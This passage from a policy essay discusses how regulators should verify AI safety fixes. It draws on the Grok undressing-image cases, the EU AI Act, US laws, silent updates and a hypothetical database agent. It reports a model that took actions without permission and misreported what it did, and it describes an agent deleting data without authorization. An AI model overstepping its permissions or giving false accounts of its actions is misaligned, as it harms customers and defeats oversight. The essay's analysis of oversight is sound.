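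Restoring access quickly is defensible if the regulator keeps checking, since a block also takes the chatbot away from people who use it harmlessly. The danger is that other countries may treat a provisional decision as proof that the fix works. Gadget Pilipinas' *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges* reported that the Philippine technology secretary told xAI that if it protected Filipinos, "you can use us as a reference in other countries".

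### Brazil and the Netherlands ask for proof

On January 20 Brazil's data protection authority, federal prosecutors and consumer agency told X to stop Grok from sexualizing children and non-consenting adults. They also wanted X to set up a procedure within 30 days for finding and removing such images already on the platform, according to IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil*. They based these demands partly on tests by government institutions, Agência Brasil (2026) reported.

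X replied that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts, according to Firstpost. Those figures did not show whether Grok would refuse similar requests. The authorities rejected the response on February 11. X had supplied no evidence, technical documentation or monitoring to show that its measures worked, and preliminary tests indicated that Grok was still producing the images, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). X was given five business days to document that its corrections worked, and it had to send the prosecutors monthly reports that included the numbers of removals and suspensions.

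Documentation was the right thing to request, but the monthly numbers have the same weakness as X's first reply. Removals could fall because Grok makes fewer images or because X looks for them less carefully. Sending Grok a similar set of test requests every month would be more informative.

In the Netherlands, the evidence came from Offlimits, a private foundation that combats online abuse, which sued xAI and X in February. On March 6 the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still allowed such images, and said that the safeguards for real people applied worldwide. Three days later Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and got back a video of him undressing, with no check on whether he had consented.

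The judge also noted that the companies said their measures made it impossible to generate sexual images of children, yet argued in the same case that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. The judge further found that the January measures covered Grok on X and on its website but apparently not in the standalone app. On March 26 the judge held that Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt about whether the measures worked, and that the companies had not sufficiently shown that they did.

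The court banned xAI from generating such images and barred X from offering Grok while it could still produce them. Both companies had to confirm in writing how they had complied. Each day of non-compliance costs €100,000, up to a total of €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

xAI had argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalized for what malicious users do, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026). It is true that no filter is perfect, and that one successful request shows that a failure is possible without showing how common it is. At Grok's scale, however, even a good filter can leave a great deal of harm. If a filter had blocked 99 percent of the estimated three million images, about 30,000 would still have got through. xAI was also in a much better position than Offlimits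 to measure the failure rate.

Before the hearing, the companies asked Offlimits for its exact prompts so they could investigate. The request was reasonable, but a developer can block only the prompts it receives and leave similar ones working. A tester who shares some prompts should therefore keep others back for the retest.

The Dutch test came about five weeks after the last of the three Southeast Asian governments began to restore access. It casts doubt on the assurances they had accepted, though Grok may not have behaved the same way in every country. The European Commission had already opened an investigation on January 26, under the EU's law on online platforms, into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

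### Corrective action under the EU AI Act

Most of these authorities relied on privacy, consumer or cybercrime law. The EU AI Act deals with faulty AI directly and has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in machines. If a provider has reason to think that such a system does not meet the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

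The provider assesses the system against the requirements before selling it, in some cases with an outside body. A later change can require a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, which Ferrario and Hatherley explain is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

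Under these rules, an emergency patch may require a new assessment because nobody foresaw it and it arguably "affects" compliance by restoring it. A provider could therefore owe a new assessment for a correction that the Act required it to make immediately. But Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many changes need no new assessment even though they alter how people should rely on the system.

Under the 2026 amendments, most of the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

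Chatbots usually run on general-purpose models, whose developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had enforcement powers. It can evaluate a model itself and require the developer to mitigate any serious systemic risk it finds. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers a remedy, the Commission can make that offer binding, much as the CPSC approves a company's action plan.

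A voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU rules. Those who sign it prepare a safety report on each covered model and must update the report when something seriously undermines its conclusions. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the update before releasing the change. This is the closest the EU rules come to requiring evidence before a developer releases a chatbot patch, but the developer judges whether the change is serious enough to require an update.

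### US laws on frameworks, incidents and audits

US state laws focus on what developers publish and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. At the federal level, the White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments.

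| Rule | What it provides | Must the developer prove that a fix worked? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Immediate correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall | In effect yes, since the system must meet the requirements again |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Incident reports; the Commission can require mitigation or withdrawal | Only if the Commission demands it, or a signer of the code has to update its safety report |
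| California SB 53 | Published frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Not for each fix, though an auditor might find one that failed |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | No, because it is not binding |

A developer in California could therefore report an incident on time, announce a patch and never measure whether the patch worked. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because developers can be fined for breaking the promises in their frameworks, the law also gives them a reason to promise little.

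### What companies promise when a risk appears after release

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, but a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The study covers frameworks published by late 2025, and the scores are based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

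The frameworks were especially weak on problems that emerge after release. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on looking for new kinds of risk in deployed models. Meta did better because it planned periodic exercises to identify new threats and said it would design tests for them. It did not say how often it would hold the exercises.

Companies also said little about how they would know that a safeguard was still working. None set a substantive numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting fewer than 1 percent of attempts to bypass them succeed, and none showed that its safeguards met the company's own thresholds. Google DeepMind wrote that it "may" update its mitigations if monitoring after release showed a need. For models that needed its stricter protections, Anthropic went further and committed to specifying in advance what evidence would show that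 the system was operating within the accepted risk, and to reviewing performance regularly. That standard of evidence resembles the pass mark in an FDA change control plan, although Anthropic set it without a regulator's agreement.

AI companies' promises to stop developing or running a model were mostly conditional. OpenAI committed to halting further development at its highest capability threshold but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". A regulator would struggle to prove that xAI had broken this promise, because xAI decides which risks are unjustifiable and said only that it "may" act.

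Outside checks were even rarer. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on letting third parties repeat their safeguard tests, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish findings without interference. In the Grok case, however, outsiders supplied the evidence that the fix had failed.

### Silent updates

Even a good outside test has limited value if the developer can change the system the next day without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects its behavior for users without corresponding public disclosure. They distinguish three layers at which a developer can make such a change:

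- The model layer contains the weights, which change through retraining or compression.
- The system layer contains everything around the model, such as its standing instructions, filters, tools, and the routing that decides which model answers a request.
- The surface layer is the product through which people reach the model. A chatbot may behave differently from the version that businesses connect to their own software, even under the same name.

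Most legal duties concern the model layer. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, whether someone has substantially modified a general-purpose model depends partly on how much computing the change took. A new filter takes almost none. The modest retraining that Usama and Qadir tested changed a tenth of a model's answers to unrelated questions.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that sell access to their models, using only information available to outsiders. They found that developers announce new models much more reliably than changes to existing ones:

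| What outsiders could find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to keep using one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to confirm that the model in service is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

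None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. A name can also stay the same while the model changes. DeepSeek offered "deepseek-chat" continuously for 19 months, and the name covered ten documented releases in that time. OpenAI identified the models in its 40-page safety report on GPT-5 only by general names, so a customer who uses a dated version cannot tell whether the results apply to it. Anthropic came closest to full identification by naming the fixed version it had tested, but some of its figures on dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

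A single researcher assigned the scores, though a co-author checked the evidence. The scores measure only what developers disclose, so a developer with a low score may still keep excellent internal records. But a regulator without access to those records cannot tell whether the system that passed a test in March is the one people are using in April.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that each evaluation still needs to be linked to an identifiable version of the model, and that this is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate already labels each version it runs with a hash, or digital fingerprint. A hash doesn't reveal the model's weights, so developers who keep their models secret could publish one too, though outsiders would still need an auditor to confirm that it matched the system in service. The hash would also have to cover the system's instructions and filters, because otherwise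 a developer could remove a safety filter without changing the hash.

Their formal proposal replaces vague legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers. A large change in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full new safety evaluation. If answers to a fixed set of prompts changed by more than a set limit, the developer would have to update its documentation. The developer would also have to record any change to the instructions, filters, tools or routing in a disclosed log within a fixed period. Under this third rule, xAI would have had to log each of its January changes to Grok's filters, which would have given the Dutch court a more reliable record than the lawyers' letters.

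The limits would be hard to set, and developers could tune their models to the fixed prompts while other behavior drifted. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some secret. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in the public interest, because six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict, or could plausibly restrict, such testing.

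Version records would also help with withdrawals. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon planned to keep offering it on its cloud service for another 143 days. That was a routine retirement, but if the reason had been a dangerous flaw, a regulator would have needed to know which companies still offered the model.

### Should a developer need permission to repair a model?

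The best argument for light rules is that they allow fast repairs. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within hours of recognizing the problem. If it had needed a regulator's approval, hundreds of millions of people would have kept using the flattering version during the review. Strict rules could also lead developers to postpone small improvements, and a detailed public description of a new filter could help people evade it. Ferrario and Hatherley warn that a duty to tell users about every change would overload them and disrupt their work.

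These are good arguments against requiring permission before every patch, but they don't justify accepting a patch without evidence afterward. xAI and X changed Grok within days, but two months later Offlimits could still use it to undress a man in a photograph. A requirement to test the January safeguards and publish the results might have helped him, while a faster patch would not have.

Regulators can allow immediate repair and still require proof that it works. Medical device makers can already begin most corrections before telling the FDA, then report those that reduce a health risk. Brazil went further and gave X five business days to document that its measures worked. An authority that has blocked a service has even more leverage because it can run its own tests before lifting the block.

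How long a developer should test a patch before releasing it could depend on what the patch changes. A developer can add a filter or restrict access at once, because both are easy to reverse and a mistake usually makes the model refuse some harmless requests. Retraining can unintentionally change answers on other subjects, so it is safer to restrict the dangerous function first and release the retrained model after testing it.

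## Applying the acceptance criteria to an AI patch

A hypothetical AI agent maintains databases for business customers. It handles a million tasks a week and deletes data without permission in about one task in 20,000, or about 50 times a week. The developer could add an instruction to ask before deleting anything, install a filter that holds each deletion command until the customer approves it, or retrain the agent on examples in which it asks first.

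The agent is hypothetical, but a real model has had the same fault. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that would continue with a task without asking the user for permission. The model also wasn't always honest about what it had done. OpenAI could withhold its model, but the hypothetical developer already has customers who rely on its agent.

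### Removing the cause

Under the order of precedence, the developer should first try to eliminate the hazard through design, but none of its patches does that with any certainty. The developer could instead remove the agent's permission to delete. The database would then reject any delete command, regardless of why the agent issued it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates claims that rest on outside controls, such as access limits and filters, from claims about a model's own trained behavior. The distinction matters because an engineer can check a database's access settings in minutes, but would need many thousands of tests to learn how reliably a retrained agent asks before acting.

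Customers would lose one of the functions they pay for, clearing out old records. A milder redesign would have the agent move data to a holding area, where customers could recover it for 30 days. The agent would make as many mistakes, but customers could undo most of them, and less severe failures need less reliable safeguards. Before considering any patch, a regulator should ask why the developer has not made this change.

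### Switching the patch off

The developer should run the agent without the patch in an isolated copy of a customer's system. Removing the instructions or the filter should return the rate of unauthorized deletions to about one in 20,000, and the regulator can then judge how bad a patch failure would be. The developer can't switch retraining off, so it has to use the old version for comparison. It should also test the retrained agent with its filter disabled, because a working filter could hide that the retraining had failed.

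Each patch can fail by loss or by erroneous operation:

| Patch | If it stops working | If it acts when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Other text in a long task overrides them, and the agent deletes as before | The agent interrupts routine work with questions |
| Filter | Unapproved deletions go through | It halts a legitimate job halfway |
| Retraining | The agent deletes without asking in situations unlike the training examples | The agent abandons tasks it should finish |

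A developer can build the filter so that a crash blocks every deletion, but stopping is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Similarly, an agent that halts while moving records between two databases could leave both incomplete. The filter should therefore check the whole job before the agent starts, or be able to undo the finished part.

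OpenAI faced the risk of making GPT-6.1 Astra overcautious. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less lazy than earlier ones but fell short on authorization. A developer that retrains an agent to be more careful should therefore report both how many tasks the agent leaves unfinished and how many deletions it makes without permission.

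### Relying on the customer to notice

The filter protects customers only if they read each request before approving it. If 2 percent of tasks involve a legitimate deletion, customers would receive about 20,000 legitimate requests a week and 50 dangerous ones, or 400 to one. After approving hundreds of harmless requests, many people would stop reading them, much as the Therac-25 operator routinely pressed a key to continue. If customers approved 60 percent of the dangerous requests, 30 unauthorized deletions a week would still go through.

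The new instructions and the retraining both make the agent ask the customer, so both depend on the customer paying attention. The holding area protects data even when nobody is paying attention. With a holding area, the filter could ask only about deletions that customers cannot undo, and customers would be more likely to read those few requests.

### Side effects and field data

The developer should check whether retraining has changed unrelated answers. In the change-impact analysis for any of the patches, the developer should also look for other routes to the same harm. For example, an agent that cannot delete a table might overwrite it with blanks. Mint reported that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes turned to external tools and services even when that might be unsafe, so this is a realistic concern.

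Tests also need to vary the wording of each request. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small wording changes made leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5 to 20 percent of the time. An agent that asks first when a customer says "tidy up the archive" may not ask when the customer says "make some space."

If the developer says its patch makes unauthorized deletions 10 times rarer, the new rate would be one in 200,000 tasks. By the rule of three, 600,000 tasks without an unauthorized deletion would support that claim, and the agent completes that many in about four days. Few physical products produce evidence so quickly. But the developer has to count unauthorized deletions by checking each deletion in the database's own logs against recorded permissions, because customers may not notice missing records for months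 and an agent's account of its own actions may be false.

Within days, a regulator could reasonably accept the holding area and the filter as an interim remedy. It could accept retraining as the final remedy once the agent had passed its tests with the filter off. The new instructions are worth adding because they take almost no effort, but a regulator should not rely on them alone.

### Practices that carry over from other products

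Developers can adopt staged release almost unchanged. Releasing an update to a small group first limits the damage it can do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites two updates that did great harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

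A small group also produces evidence more slowly. If 5 percent of customers get the retrained agent, it will handle 50,000 tasks a week, and the developer will need 12 weeks without an unauthorized deletion to support the claim of a tenfold reduction. Showing that the patch has helped at all would take just over a week. The developer could start with 5 percent, keep the filter for everyone else, and expand once it had evidence that the patch helped.

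Rollback is also possible if the developer keeps the old weights, instructions and filter together as one version. Rolling back would undo the side effects of retraining but bring back the original flaw, so the filter would have to stay in place. If the deletion rate stays too high, a regulator can also reopen its decision, as NHTSA did with Waymo.

### Where AI lacks what aviation takes for granted

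Aviation regulators can compare a failure rate with an agreed limit. Levy and Perl found no major AI framework that quantifies acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority set a maximum failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's true failure rate without access to its weights. If the authority allowed one unauthorized deletion per million tasks, the developer would need three million tasks without an unauthorized deletion, which is equivalent to three weeks of traffic.

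Levy and Perl propose a test that makes small random changes to an input and estimates how often the answer becomes wrong. Its estimates were within 1 percent of the true failure rates on small networks where researchers could calculate those rates exactly. They demonstrate the test on an automatic braking system. It would be much harder to use on an agent that may take a hundred steps to finish a task, because there is no single answer to judge right or wrong.

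An aircraft also has approved speed and altitude limits, whereas a general-purpose agent may receive any request in any language. The FDA addressed this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency considers testing every conceivable input impractical. The agency is exploring whether to assess these devices somewhat like clinicians, first on knowledge and safe behavior and then under real or realistic conditions.

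One option in the FDA's paper is shadow deployment, in which a system works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. The hypothetical developer could have the retrained agent propose deletions on real tasks without carrying them out. This would expose rare failures without harming anyone, and the agent would be less likely to recognize that it is being tested than with artificial tasks.

Some users will try to defeat the patch. A gust of wind exceeds what an aircraft's elevator can correct only by chance, but an attacker can try thousands of phrasings and publish the one that works. The failure rate among people who use that phrasing could then approach 100 percent, even if it had been one in 200,000 the week before. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate. A developer therefore needs to keep attacking its own patch after release, and should not treat a low failure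 rate in ordinary use as evidence that the patch resists attack.

### Safety cases for systems that keep changing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Such arguments traditionally assume that the system stays the same between formal design changes. AI systems change much more often, sometimes through silent updates that the system's owner never hears about. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a pattern whose main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U." The claim needs several kinds of support:

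- The developer followed a formal procedure for controlling the change, including a way to roll it back.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline from the old one on safety benchmarks.
- Safety performance indicators, which the developer keeps measuring in use, stay within limits it declared in advance.
- Records show that somebody revalidated and approved the updated safety case.

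The comparison between versions needs to be stricter when the update is a remedy, because a patch that does nothing is no worse than the flawed version and would otherwise pass. The hypothetical developer should have to show a stated improvement, such as a tenfold reduction in unauthorized deletions. A small test can also miss that an update made the agent worse. The old agent would average 0.1 unauthorized deletions in 2,000 tasks, so even if an update doubled the rate, about four in five tests of that size would find none.

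In their case study, Lee and colleagues compared pairs of human reviewers of government tenders with pairs in which GPT-4o replaced one human. Across 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 3.0 percent for the human pairs and 2.8 percent for the mixed pairs. Both rates were below the 5 percent limit, but the difference between them is less than one tender in 200, so it is hardly evidence of an improvement.

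The indicators link the safety case to what happens after release. For the database agent, the developer could promise no more than five unauthorized deletions per million tasks and set a limit on the share of tasks left unfinished. Lee and colleagues want every safety case to state what would trigger revalidation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds that a case should justify how long it remains valid and explain what observed behavior would invalidate it.

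In the hypothetical case, the claim could lapse if deletions exceeded the limit, the supplier replaced the underlying model, or the agent gained a new tool. The developer would then withdraw the claim. Because that alone would not stop the agent from deleting, the agent would also lose its permission to delete until new evidence supported the claim.

This practice is still immature. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10 percent linked safety claims to monitoring and management decisions after release. External reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro praised its unusually explicit argument but could not tell whether the "model" included tools and guardrails. A regulator judging an AI patch would need to know this, because the patch may be a filter, which is outside the model. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three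 months.

### Should advanced AI need approval like a drug or an aircraft?

Supporters of approval before release argue that some harms are too severe to address afterward. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants companies to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes Hinton's comparison with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects before regulators had adequate evidence. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and compensation funds depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm, and that nobody could pay for a catastrophe.

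Approval also makes companies produce evidence they might otherwise never collect. The AI Now Institute (2024) considers this a central lesson of the FDA, and wants evidence about the benefits of AI as well as its safety. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that AI companies largely judge their own products, while drug companies must run trials under an FDA framework. *Certified Safe* (2024) also favors seriously considering approval for the most advanced models, but only after governments take several preparatory steps.

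Levy and Perl say that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. This impressive record excludes the 737 MAX crashes because MCAS did what Boeing had specified. An AI regulator that copied only aviation's rules for checking code could likewise overlook a dangerous specification.

Opponents say approval would be too slow. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told G20 governments in September 2026 that medicines and aircraft can take years to approve, while AI companies introduce new models every two months. IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* reported that Sacks expected models to wait in a long queue. The concern seems reasonable because the review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, although the reviewers worked part-time.

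Delay can also cause deaths. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that slow approval of beta blockers, a type of heart drug, caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials get blamed for approving a harmful product but not for the deaths caused by delaying a beneficial one. It adds that large companies can afford the paperwork much more easily than startups. However, the comparison with drugs is weaker for a general-purpose model, because no single trial can measure all its benefits and harms.

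*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes medicine and aviation as useful but imperfect examples, because AI changes quickly and experts disagree more about what to measure. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says full FDA review would be prohibitively slow and expensive for many medical AI products, yet many could do far more harm than an average device if they performed badly. Their performance also depends on how each hospital uses them, which is hard to test before sale.

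*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes the more limited argument that aviation's requirements for traceable, complete specifications could apply to the documents that govern an AI system's behavior, though not to the system itself. This would help a regulator see what the database agent should do, but it would not show that the agent does it.

The US government already restricts some AI models without a formal approval system. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and it reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit another release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, and calls for Congress to create an expert agency instead. With published criteria, a developer would at least know what it had to prove.

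### Does slow approval leave users exposed to a known flaw?

Requiring approval for every change would delay repairs as well as new models. The FDA used to require makers of machine-learning devices to freeze their algorithms before sale and seek approval again after a change, according to MIT Technology Review's *The FDA wants to regulate machine learning in health care* (2019). If the database agent's patch needed a six-month review, customers would suffer about 1,300 unauthorized deletions during that time. Releasing the patch without the review would prevent about 1,170 of them if the patch were 90 percent effective.

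This is a serious objection to reviewing every patch in advance, but the product does not have to stay in full use during the review. The 737 MAX, for example, stayed grounded during its review. On the first day, the hypothetical developer could remove the agent's permission to delete records, and customers could delete their records themselves while the regulator studied the patch.

A regulator could also approve what an agent may do, such as taking irreversible actions, instead of approving each version of the model. The developer could then release a new version every two months if each one met the agreed limits.

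The objection is much stronger when people would suffer without the product. If a hospital has no other way to read urgent scans at night, switching off a flawed AI system could harm more patients than leaving it on. The regulator would have to compare the two risks, as doctors did with the Fidelis heart leads, and might reasonably allow an unproven patch immediately while collecting evidence on every scan.
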